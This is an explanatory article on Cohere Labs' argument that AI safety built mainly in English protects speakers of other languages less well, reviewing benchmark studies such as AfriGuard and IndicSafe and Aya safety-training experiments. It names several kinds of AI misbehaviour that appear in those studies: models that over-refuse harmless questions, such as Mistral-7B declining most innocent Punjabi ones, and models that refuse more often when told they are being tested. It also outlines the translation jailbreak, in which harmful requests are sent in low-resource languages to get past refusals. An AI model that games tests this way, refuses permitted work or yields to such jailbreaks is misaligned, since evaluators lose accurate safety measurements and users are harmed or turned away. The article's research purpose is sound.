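# Cohere Labs on the language gap in AI safety

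## The argument that safety built in English leaves other languages exposed

Cohere Labs is the non-profit research division of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models (LLMs), the systems that power chatbots. Since 2024 the lab has argued that developers build and test safety measures for these models mainly in English, and that these measures protect speakers of other languages less well. The language gap is the difference between English and other languages in how well AI models work and how safe they are.

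### Cohere Labs and Aya

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. Sara Hooker joined in 2022 to lead its research lab, which was called Cohere For AI until 2025. Marzieh Fadaee, a staff research scientist at the lab, succeeded Hooker in September 2025. According to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, the company describes the unit as a "hybrid lab" because it has its own research staff and also supports independent researchers around the world who work with it. Cohere sells language models, including one for machine translation, and so has a commercial interest in AI that works in many languages.

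Much of the lab's multilingual work is done through Aya, a project that releases models and datasets for anyone to download and build on. About 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries took part. The original Aya model covers 101 languages, and Cohere Labs, on its *Aya* page, counts more than 50 of them as previously underserved. Tiny Aya, a family of models released in February 2026, covers more than 70 languages and is small enough to run offline on everyday devices, as Fadaee's interviewer notes in World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026). Even the original Aya covers less than 2% of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages.

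### How a model becomes safe, and where English dominates

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, where English accounts for about half of the content. At that point the model will continue racist text as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it on example requests with good replies. After that, people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to avoid harmful content and to recognise and decline harmful requests. A reply that declines such a request is called a refusal.

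The datasets for both kinds of training focus almost entirely on English, according to *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls a language low-resource when researchers have studied it little and few good datasets exist for it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists Bengali as low-resource even though it has well over 200 million speakers. A model might therefore be trained on thousands of English examples of declining to help build a bomb and none in Yoruba. Whether it also declines in Yoruba depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another. Much of the dispute about the lab's argument is over how strong that transfer is.

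Developers use red-teaming to find what the training missed. Testers send the model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives a harmful answer despite its training. Testers who write only in English can miss failures that appear only in other languages. Machine-translating English test requests is an easy way to cover more languages, and the lab does it, but Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated request can lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense. A harmless reply to such a request doesn't show that the model is safe.

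Translation also misses requests that nobody would think to write in English. For its Aya Red-teaming dataset, the lab paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write their own harmful requests and label the harm in each as global or local. Harm counts as global if people worldwide recognise it as harm, and as local if it depends on a particular culture or history. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten African languages, gives ethnic tensions, political grievances and conflicts between communities as examples of what existing multilingual tests may miss.

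Many products also use a guardrail model, a separate model that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe so that the product can block the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) describes current guardrail models as predominantly Western-centric and best suited to high-resource languages. It also criticizes most of them for relying on rigid lists of harm categories, which fit poorly in societies that the lists' writers did not have in mind. A guardrail model can fail a Hausa speaker by letting harmful text through or by blocking an innocent question. A count of harmful answers misses the blocked questions.

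Measurement has the same bias. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' replies. A judge with a poor grasp of Wolof will misread Wolof replies. Even with a good judge, a crude scoring scheme counts it as a refusal when a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its reply is garbled or off the point. Azime and colleagues call this kind of failure incidental non-assistance.

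An average can also hide poor safety in a single language. If a model responds safely to 98% of harmful requests in nine languages and to 60% in a tenth, its average is about 94%, but its worst-case score, meaning the score in its least safe language, is 60%. Fadaee told World Summit AI that averaging over languages loses "the long tail of performance".

### The lab's case

Cohere Labs built its case over about two years. Its first document, *The AI Language Gap* (June 2024), is a short policy primer on language coverage in general. It lists safety third among the consequences of the gap, after the exclusion of whole communities and the spread of North American viewpoints. The second primer, *Translating Safety* (December 2024), is entirely about safety.

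In May 2025, Aidan Peppin, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, written for policymakers as well as researchers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the academic literature, came out the same month. *AfriGuard* is the newest of the main documents, dated 26 October 2026 on Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* page, and the least connected to the lab. Kreutzer is its only author from Cohere Labs, and its first authors work at Saarland University and with Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages.

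*The Multilingual Divide* gives the fullest version of the argument, which begins with resources. Digital text, computing power and researchers are concentrated around a few languages, and other languages tend to face all these shortages at once. For example, a group that wants to build a safety dataset in Wolof needs Wolof text, Wolof speakers to label it, machines to train on and money for all of these.

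Safety work then concentrates on languages with more resources, because researchers test with the datasets they have, in languages they can read. Yong and colleagues found that even well-resourced languages other than English get little attention in the literature.

The language gap harms ordinary users most directly. Someone who asks an innocent question in a language that safety work has not covered is more likely to get a toxic, biased or false answer. Peppin and colleagues describe a "sharp cliff in performance" that raises the risk for non-English speakers.

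Other people look for harmful answers deliberately. An English speaker can machine-translate a request into a low-resource language, send it to the model and translate the answer back, without knowing the language. The lab relies partly on outside work for this point. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used low-resource languages to jailbreak GPT-4 in 2023, and Yue Deng and colleagues built a set of jailbreak requests in ten languages. Anyone can therefore exploit a weakness in one language, and a weapon recipe extracted through Zulu endangers people in London as much as people in Durban.

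This last step matters most politically because it gives even a government that cares only about English speakers a reason to act. Without it, the language gap is a question of fairness to people whom AI companies may hardly count as customers.

The harm to ordinary users and the harm from attackers arise under somewhat different conditions, though. An attacker needs a model that writes the language well enough to give usable instructions and fails to refuse. A model that writes only broken Wolof is of little use to an attacker, but it may still misinform or insult a Wolof speaker. Jailbreak tests therefore cannot establish how ordinary users fare. The danger from attackers is probably greatest in languages where a model has become fluent without matching safety training, and these may not be the languages with the least data.

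### Why the gap may feed itself

*The Multilingual Divide* describes a feedback loop that could unintentionally widen the gap. Developers now train new models partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by existing models, and use LLM judges to select the best of it. Both techniques work best in languages where models are already good. A strong English model generates clean examples in English but awkward or mistaken ones in Wolof. A judge that handles English well filters out the bad English examples but cannot reliably identify the bad Wolof ones, so the next model trains on good and bad Wolof examples together. English therefore improves more than Wolof, and the gap is wider when the next round of training begins.

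Researchers who want to close the gap find it hard to avoid this loop. Azime and colleagues had the model Grok 3 write their scenarios, requests and replies in English, used Google's translation service to translate them into the ten African languages, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge how models responded. Three native speakers also assessed each scenario, three labelled each request as safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected the translations. Human checks like these interrupt the loop, but they require money and qualified speakers, and the lab's argument starts from a shortage of both.

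The loop is also an argument about relative progress. Models can get better at Wolof every year and still fall further behind their performance in English. The absolute level may matter more for safety, because once a model understands a request well enough to recognise it as harmful, clumsy style might do little damage. It is therefore fair to ask how much of the lab's worry will still apply as AI improves, and one group of critics starts from that question.

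### Two rival views

These critics hold that the gap is mostly a lack of language skill. They argue that a model that barely follows instructions in a language will not follow safety rules in it either, and that the solution is a better model. Shen and colleagues gave early support for this view in *The Language Barrier* (2024). They found that models followed instructions poorly in low-resource languages and that safety training in those languages brought little or no improvement, which suggests that the problem is more than a lack of safety examples. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found that models gave less harmful help when adversarial requests were in Korean rather than English, though Korean has far more data behind it than Wolof. Fadaee disagrees with the general idea. When World Summit AI asked for the biggest misconception about building AI for a global audience,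 Fadaee answered, "Maybe that scaling solves everything."

Others accept that safety training happens mostly in English but doubt that this does much harm, because what a model learns in English largely carries over to other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found that training models on English examples alone reduced toxic output across 17 languages. The paper contrasted this result with earlier findings that training a model to withstand malicious requests transfers poorly. Wang and colleagues made a broader claim in 2026, in work that *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) summarises and qualifies. They isolated a single pattern of internal activity behind refusals in English, showed that it transfers across 14 languages, and argued that refusal is largely independent of language. The two sides overlap, since Yong,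 a co-author of the 2024 paper, later led the May 2025 survey with researchers from Cohere Labs.

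## Whether models are still less safe in other languages

### The early results on GPT-4

The oldest evidence that Cohere Labs relies on is a 2023 study of OpenAI's GPT-4 by Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University. The study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

The 79% success rate includes every request that drew a harmful answer from GPT-4 in at least one of four languages. The rates for the individual languages were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. Each better-resourced language, also measured individually, had a rate below 15%. When a harmful answer in any of a group's four languages counted as a success, the rate was 11% for Arabic, Hindi, Italian and Mandarin, and 22% for a middle group of Bengali, Hebrew, Thai and Ukrainian.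 The like-for-like comparison is therefore 79% against 11%. That comparison better reflects the threat from attackers, who can try one language after another. The single-language rates are a better guide to how well GPT-4's safety training worked in a given language.

Much of GPT-4's apparent safety in Guarani came from its poor grasp of the language. Those figures put Guarani, at 16%, close to Bengali, at 13%, but GPT-4 refused 81% of the harmful requests in Bengali and only 18% in Guarani. About two thirds of its Guarani replies were unclear because GPT-4 produced nonsense, misunderstood the request or merely translated it into English.

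Shen and colleagues found both problems in *The Language Barrier*, and Cohere Labs reproduces their results in *The Multilingual Divide*. In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to at most 2% of malicious requests, and nearly all its replies were relevant. The introduction to *The Language Barrier* gives 35% harmful and 80% relevant for low-resource languages, but the results for the nine low-resource languages average about 30% and 74%. The harmful percentages are shares of the relevant replies only. In Igbo, for example, 38% of the relevant replies were harmful, or about 27% of all replies.

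All these figures come from GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. They show that the gap was once very large, but not whether it still exists.

### What AfriGuard tested

*AfriGuard*, the October 2026 study by Azime and colleagues, provides much newer evidence. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. These languages differ widely in how much training text is available. One large public collection of web text holds about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili and 5 megabytes of Wolof.

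Grok 3 wrote the dataset's scenarios, each set in a particular country or region. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safeguards sometimes stopped them from writing about sensitive topics. One scenario concerns swindlers who collect donations in the name of a UN refugee agency in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe requests and two unsafe ones. In the Goma case, one safe request is about how to register a charity there, and one unsafe request is for help with a fraudulent appeal. Because the dataset includes both kinds, a model can't score well by refusing everything that mentions refugees and money. Each language has about 2,000 requests, half of them reserved for testing.

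The native speakers who checked the material judged nearly all the scenarios plausible, except in Wolof, where they found about 15% implausible. All three labellers agreed 99% of the time on whether a request was safe or unsafe, although the researchers had first asked teams with lower agreement to review their labels.

Every model received the requests in both the African languages and English. Both versions describe the same Ghanaian or Ethiopian situation, so a model that knows little about Ghana is at a disadvantage in both. The difference between the two scores should therefore come mostly from language. Some of it may come from the translation, since even corrected machine translation can differ from what a Twi speaker would type.

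The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2,500 replies per model. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both useful help with safe requests and clear refusals of unsafe ones, so a score of 49 does not mean that a model helped with 51% of harmful requests. The judge scored language quality separately. The table shows Azime and colleagues' results, averaged over the ten languages.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap in points | Language quality, African languages |
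|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
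| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

Every model scored lower in the African languages than in English, so on this evidence the gap persists. It ranges from 2 to 44 points, and a model's English score doesn't predict it well. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B score almost the same in English but are 14 points apart in the African languages. A company choosing among four of the smaller models on English safety tests would see almost no difference, because all four score between 76 and 80 in English, but they range from 32 to 55 in the African languages.

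The results are unfavorable to Cohere, whose research lab supplied one of the study's authors and a grant for access to its models. Tiny Aya Global, which Cohere Labs built for wide language coverage, scores 31 points lower outside English. It still scores considerably higher in the African languages than Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, and Qwen3.5 4B, although all three score similarly in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen adapted to African languages, scores higher still. Deliberate work on a language seems to help small models, but not enough to bring them close to the top-scoring models.

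Guardrail models did badly at the simpler task of labelling the requests as safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues graded the labels with a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53% or less, when random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. Larger models were not always better, as the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter version. Most of the general-purpose closed models did much better than the guardrail models.

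The study also asked models to sort requests into ten categories of harm, and none reached 60%. That result has less to do with language, because the best models struggled with the categories in English too.

### Failing to help without refusing

GPT-4's unclear replies in Guarani were incidental non-assistance, meaning that they were harmless only because they were useless. Azime and colleagues often found such replies in the African languages.

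Gibberish answers can distort a count of refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each language. In English it refuses 75 and helps with 25. In Wolof it refuses 30, helps with 10 and answers the other 60 with gibberish. If researchers treat everything except harmful help as a refusal, they will count 90 refusals in Wolof and 75 in English. The model will look safer in Wolof, even though it clearly refused less than half as many requests there.

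The distortion is worst for the weakest models because they produce the most gibberish. It also makes progress look like decline. If a new version writes fluent Wolof but has no better safety training, some of those 60 useless replies will become useful, and the count of harmful answers will rise.

AfriGuard's judge avoids this by giving no credit for safety to a reply that is harmless only because it is broken. This is reasonable, but it means that some failures are useless replies rather than dangerous ones. That is probably true of many of Llama 3.1 8B's failures, since its language quality score in the African languages is 8.4. Its 44-point gap therefore does not show that an attacker would get much more out of it in Hausa than in English. The score better reflects what an ordinary Hausa speaker would experience, because half of the requests are safe and a garbled answer to a safe request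 is also a failure.

Safety and language quality broadly rise together in the table, which gives some support to the critics who attribute the gap mainly to a lack of language skill. But GPT-OSS 20B writes the African languages slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B does, yet scores 15 points higher on safety. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B scored about 91% in the African languages when asked only to label requests as safe or unsafe, the best of any open model, but its safety score was 55 when it had to answer the requests. A model can evidently identify a harmful request and still respond badly, so better comprehension alone won't close the gap.

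### Whether better models close the gap

The models at the top of the table are the best evidence for the view that better models will solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna loses 2 points outside English and Gemini 3.6 Flash loses 5. The gap is also smaller for the larger of Google's two Gemma 4 models, at 19 points for the 31B and 36 for the small E4B.

The first of these results may be biased, because GPT-5.6 Luna comes from the same family as its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a judge may favour replies that resemble its own. Azime and colleagues chose this judge because the others they tried often failed to return a rating or blocked the task over its harmful material. On unsafe requests in African languages, this happened 71% of the time with Claude Fable 5 and 36% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it happened about once in a thousand judgments.

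They also asked human reviewers to check the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, and the reviewers agreed with between 87% and 96% of them. This is only partly reassuring, because reviewing labels the judge had already assigned is an easier test than labelling the replies independently. The check also left out Oromo, Twi and Wolof, the three languages with the least web text, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. And overall agreement doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient with one model than with another.

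Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-OSS 20B also comes from OpenAI, and the judge gave it the lowest English score in the table. A judge biased toward GPT-5.6 Luna's style would presumably raise its English score as well as its scores in other languages. That could still make the gap look smaller, because two scores close to 100 can't differ by much. Gemini 3.6 Flash also has a small gap, and it comes from Google, not from the same company as the judge. The labelling task needs no judge, because native speakers supplied the correct answers, and most closed models did well there too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, with a gap of about 15 points.

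The strongest models seem to have closed most of the gap in these ten languages, but not all of it. GPT-5.6 Luna falls 3.3 points short of a perfect score in the African languages, nearly three times its 1.2-point shortfall in English. An average over ten languages may also hide a weaker result in one of them.

Developers could help settle the matter by publishing safety results for each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, describes tests with harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without product instructions, the model replied harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the model receives additional safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Both figures pool all seven languages, so a reader can't tell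 how Hindi compares with English. According to an online summary, *Section 8* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports "minimal differences" across the same seven languages.

That is evidence against a large gap, but it comes from languages where one would least expect a gap. All seven have a great deal of digital text, and none is among AfriGuard's ten. The measure would also need to change before it could work for a language such as Wolof, because Anthropic counts any reply that does not facilitate the requested harm as harmless, even gibberish. That hardly matters when a leading model answers in French, but it could matter a great deal in a language the model writes poorly.

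### Refusals that vary by language

The gap that Cohere Labs describes is sometimes reversed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmful requests in English and several Indian languages. When the prompt presented the exchange as ordinary use, Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 72% of requests in English, 80% in Hindi and 93% in Kannada. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 81% in English but 76% in Hindi and 64% in Kannada. Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, stayed within about 6 percentage points of its English rate in every Indian language tested.

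In the same experiment, models refused more often when the prompt explicitly told them that they were being tested. Qwen3-32B's refusal rates rose to 92% in English and 89% in Kannada, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 3. Safety tests may therefore understate how much less safe a model is in other languages if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Whether Gemma's 93% in Kannada is a success depends on how the model responds to innocent questions, and a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure that. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a testing framework for Indian languages and contexts, includes a set of 50 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. The correct response to every one is a refusal, so a model that refused every question would get full marks on this set.

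Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), two researchers at the software company Oracle, looked for this opposite error in *IndicSafe*, which tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 requests into each language, including 125 plainly harmless questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is. Mistral-7B, an older small model, did worst, refusing 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi. Across all the models and languages, the refusal rate for harmless questions was far lower, between 4% and 9%.

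Over the full set of requests, 35% of Mistral-7B's replies were refusals and another 46% were unsafe. It turned away ordinary Punjabi speakers while giving harmful or misleading answers to other requests. A model can therefore refuse both too much and too little, so a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that it is safer.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that replies to the same request received identical safety labels in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is the study's best-known figure, and it needs the same care as the 79% for GPT-4. Because all 12 labels have to match, moderate variation is enough to produce a low figure. If each label independently had an 84% chance of being the usual one, all 12 would match about 12% of the time. Consistency scores for individual models range from 58% for Mistral-7B to 85% for Grok-3. Cohere's Command A and Command R were in the lower half, and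 their rates of safe replies varied more across languages than those of any other model in the study.

Most of these models are well behind the current leaders, and the judge, GPT-4o, is also old. GPT-4o agreed with human labellers at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human labellers agreed with one another at only 0.67, so some of the inconsistency comes from requests that people also judge differently.

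Newer models appear to make this error much less often. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, refused 0.01% of harmless requests without product instructions and 0.59% on the consumer site, across the seven languages it tested. But when Azime and colleagues tried the same model as a judge, 11% of its judgments about safe requests in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with 3% in English. Their study had only a few hundred judgments of each kind, and rating replies is an unusual task. Anthropic also ran its tests without the extra safeguards applied when the model is deployed, and those safeguards may account for some of the blocking. They would not by themselves explain why failed or blocked judgments were more common in the African languages.

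## Whether safety training in English carries over

The most direct test of whether safety training carries over between languages would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in English only, then test it in other languages. Cohere Labs' main experiments on safety training instead show what multilingual training can achieve, because every safety-trained model whose results the lab reported had learned from several languages. Evidence on training in fewer languages comes mostly from other groups.

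### Teaching Aya to refuse

Cohere Labs first tested the original Aya model without any safety measures by asking it for help with harmful actions. Human raters judged 89% to 90% of the replies harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi, according to *Aya Model* (2024). GPT-4 also judged replies in more languages and rated fewer of them harmful in Zulu (65%) and Scots Gaelic (71%), which Aya wrote less well. So before safety training, Aya was no more dangerous in other languages than in English, which fits the lab's view that the gap appears when developers add safety training mainly in English.

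The lab first tried a preamble, a fixed instruction before each request, telling the model to check for harmful content and, if there was any, to explain that it does not engage with such requests. With a translated preamble, Aya refused 88% of harmful requests on average. Many refusals included the words "I am a LLM trained by Cohere", so the researchers assumed that Aya had learned to refuse from training examples written by Cohere's Command model. But a preamble can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the lab looked for a way to build the behaviour into the model.

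Its solution was safety context distillation. The researchers took harmful requests from two published datasets and machine-translated them into the languages the datasets lacked, which gave 1,360 training requests per language. An early version of Aya, the teacher, received each request with the preamble and wrote a refusal in the same language. The researchers then trained the final model on the requests and refusals without the preamble, so it learned to respond as if the preamble were there.

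After this training, human raters judged 4% to 11% of replies harmful, a relative reduction of roughly 88% to 96%. Of the three languages, Hindi had the highest rate. A later paper from the lab reports a reduction of 78% to 89%, which seems to be in percentage points. GPT-4 rated 5% of the final model's replies harmful, compared with 12% for its teacher with the preamble.

The safety training lowered Aya's scores on general benchmarks by between 0.2 and 3.2 points. People comparing replies to ordinary requests preferred the version without safety training 36% of the time and the safer version 28% of the time, with the rest ties. The lab did not test sophisticated jailbreaks.

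### Global and local harm

Distillation relied on machine-translated requests, whereas *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) used the 7,419 requests that native speakers wrote for the Aya Red-teaming dataset. About a third of the requests concern local harm, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. One Filipino request asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education. It is hard to decide which harms count as local, and the lab's guidelines warned the writers that many earlier submissions had labelled them wrongly.

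The lab then trained a version of Aya 23, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, in the six languages that both the model and the dataset cover: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. It took 100 of the harmful requests in each language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ model rephrase them to produce more. Command R+ and a larger Aya model answered each request, and GPT-4 chose the better reply. The lab mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 ordinary ones.

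It compared two ways of training on these examples. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred reply and makes it more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies and widens the difference between them, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

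Here $x$ is the request, $y_+$ the preferred reply and $y_-$ the rejected one. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before DPO. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which the lab set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

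At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves the probability of a harmful answer, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The table shows the results across the six languages, as judged by GPT-4. The last column gives the share of ordinary requests for which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

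| Training | Harmful replies | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | n/a |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful replies by 54.7%, the paper's headline figure. Fine-tuning alone reduced them slightly more, by 56.6%, so the benefit of adding DPO was better replies to ordinary requests. The combination also lowered the model's score on a standard translation test, from 32.3 to 25.7 when translating out of English and from 37.8 to 29.5 when translating into it. That is a substantial loss for a multilingual model, although the abstract calls the damage to general performance minimal.

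Those results come from English requests that the lab translated into the other languages. On the native speakers' own requests, harmful replies fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where harmful replies to local requests increased. The paper's introduction nonetheless claims a reduction of at least 37% across languages.

The most surprising result is that, after fine-tuning and DPO, a model trained only on local harms was safer than one trained on both local and global harms. It gave harmful replies to 7.6% of local requests and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 10.6% and 12.9% for the model trained on both. For a model trained only on global harms, the rates were 10.7% and 12.2%. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn something common to both kinds of harm. The advantage was much smaller with fine-tuning alone, where local examples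 gave 10.9% and 11.0% and the combined set gave 10.5% and 12.6%. It would be premature to conclude that developers should train only on local harms.

### How much the judge missed

In this work, GPT-4 chose the replies that the models learned to imitate and then judged whether the trained models were safe. If GPT-4 fails to detect some kind of harm, training may preserve that harm and the test will not detect it.

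The lab therefore asked native speakers to rate a sample of replies. GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's replies as harmful, while native speakers rated 56.7% as harmful. After fine-tuning and DPO, these figures fell to 14.4% and 30.5%, a relative drop of about 53% by GPT-4's ratings and 46% by human ratings. Native speakers still rated the trained model's replies as harmful about as often as GPT-4 had rated the original model's.

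Aakanksha and colleagues call the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters high. It was 79.7% for the trained model, but two raters labelling replies at random, at the same overall rates, would agree about 64% of the time. GPT-4 was more reliable at comparing models, since it ranked the original model and three trained versions in the same order as people did. The evidence that training helped is therefore fairly strong, but the percentages of harmful replies are probably much too low.

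### Merging models

Developers can also train separate models and combine their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, merged a model trained on safety examples with one trained on ordinary examples. The method that best balanced safety with performance on ordinary requests reduced harmful replies by 57.8%, compared with 54.7% for training on the mixture, and raised the preference rate on ordinary requests from 71% to 78%. Another merging method reduced harmful replies by 65.1%, but its preference rate was 63.6%.

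The lab also trained six models in one language each and merged them. The merged model was up to 6.6% less harmful than a single model trained on all six languages together. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, which suggests that languages can interfere with one another. The English-only model could have directly tested whether safety training carries over, but the paper gives results for the six models only after merging.

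In the same paper, fine-tuning and DPO on ordinary examples alone reduced harmful replies by 39%, so most of the 54.7% reduction did not require safety data. Perhaps some good behaviour carried over from the models that wrote the ordinary replies. Adding the safety examples raised the reduction from 29% to 55% in Spanish, but in Hindi the reduction was 46% without them and 43% with them. These results give some support to the critics who think better general training would solve much of the problem.

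### Evidence for transfer

None of the *Prism* runs tested the model in a language left out of its training. They show that training in six languages works in those six languages, but not how well training in English alone would have worked.

Li and colleagues did test English-only training, though for toxic language. They used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, then gave each model the beginning of a toxic passage and had it write 25 continuations. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. For the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, from the model family Cohere Labs used, it fell from 56.8% to 23.2%. The text became somewhat less fluent and, in most models, less varied.

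Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, and found components inside the models that respond to toxic text and promote toxic words in many languages. Training in English made these shared components less active, so the effect extended to languages that weren't in the training data. It was strongest in languages where a model could reliably match English sentences with their translations. In mGPT it was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. If this explanation is right, transfer should be even weaker in a language such as Wolof, which most models handle poorly, but none of the 17 languages was low-resource.

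Refusal may also be harder to transfer than the avoidance of toxic language. A model can write less toxic text by suppressing certain words and ideas, but refusing a politely worded request for a poison recipe requires it to recognise the purpose of the request and give a different kind of reply.

Guardrail models only have to recognise unsafe text. Bansal and Mishra (2025) built *CREST*, a small guardrail model for 100 languages, by training it on 13. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them, and chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group. Their tests included 11 low-resource languages outside the training set, among them Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala. They report that CREST outperforms other guardrail models of similar size, although the tests outside English were machine-translated. Because CREST relies on transfer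 from a varied set of languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, it offers little support for training in English alone.

### Evidence that refusal transfers less well

Two studies from 2026 tested refusal training more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RefusEU, a training and test dataset in 12 European languages, and concluded that safety does not reliably transfer from English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behaviour across languages, but smaller models did worse, especially in languages with fewer resources.

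*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared safety training in high-resource languages alone with training that added other languages. Adding the other languages gave better results in both models tested. After training in high-resource languages alone, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests in one multilingual test, and Qwen3-8B to 5.9%. On the ten-language jailbreak set by Deng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4%. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

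Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For English, they averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and subtracted the average over safe ones. The difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the English refusal direction. They calculated the same difference, $r_{\ell}$, for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

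$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the other language shift the model's activity along the English direction as far as harmful English requests do. For literal translations, Oppong and colleagues found values below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model they tabulated, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture changed the values little in most cases, so language seems to matter more than cultural setting.

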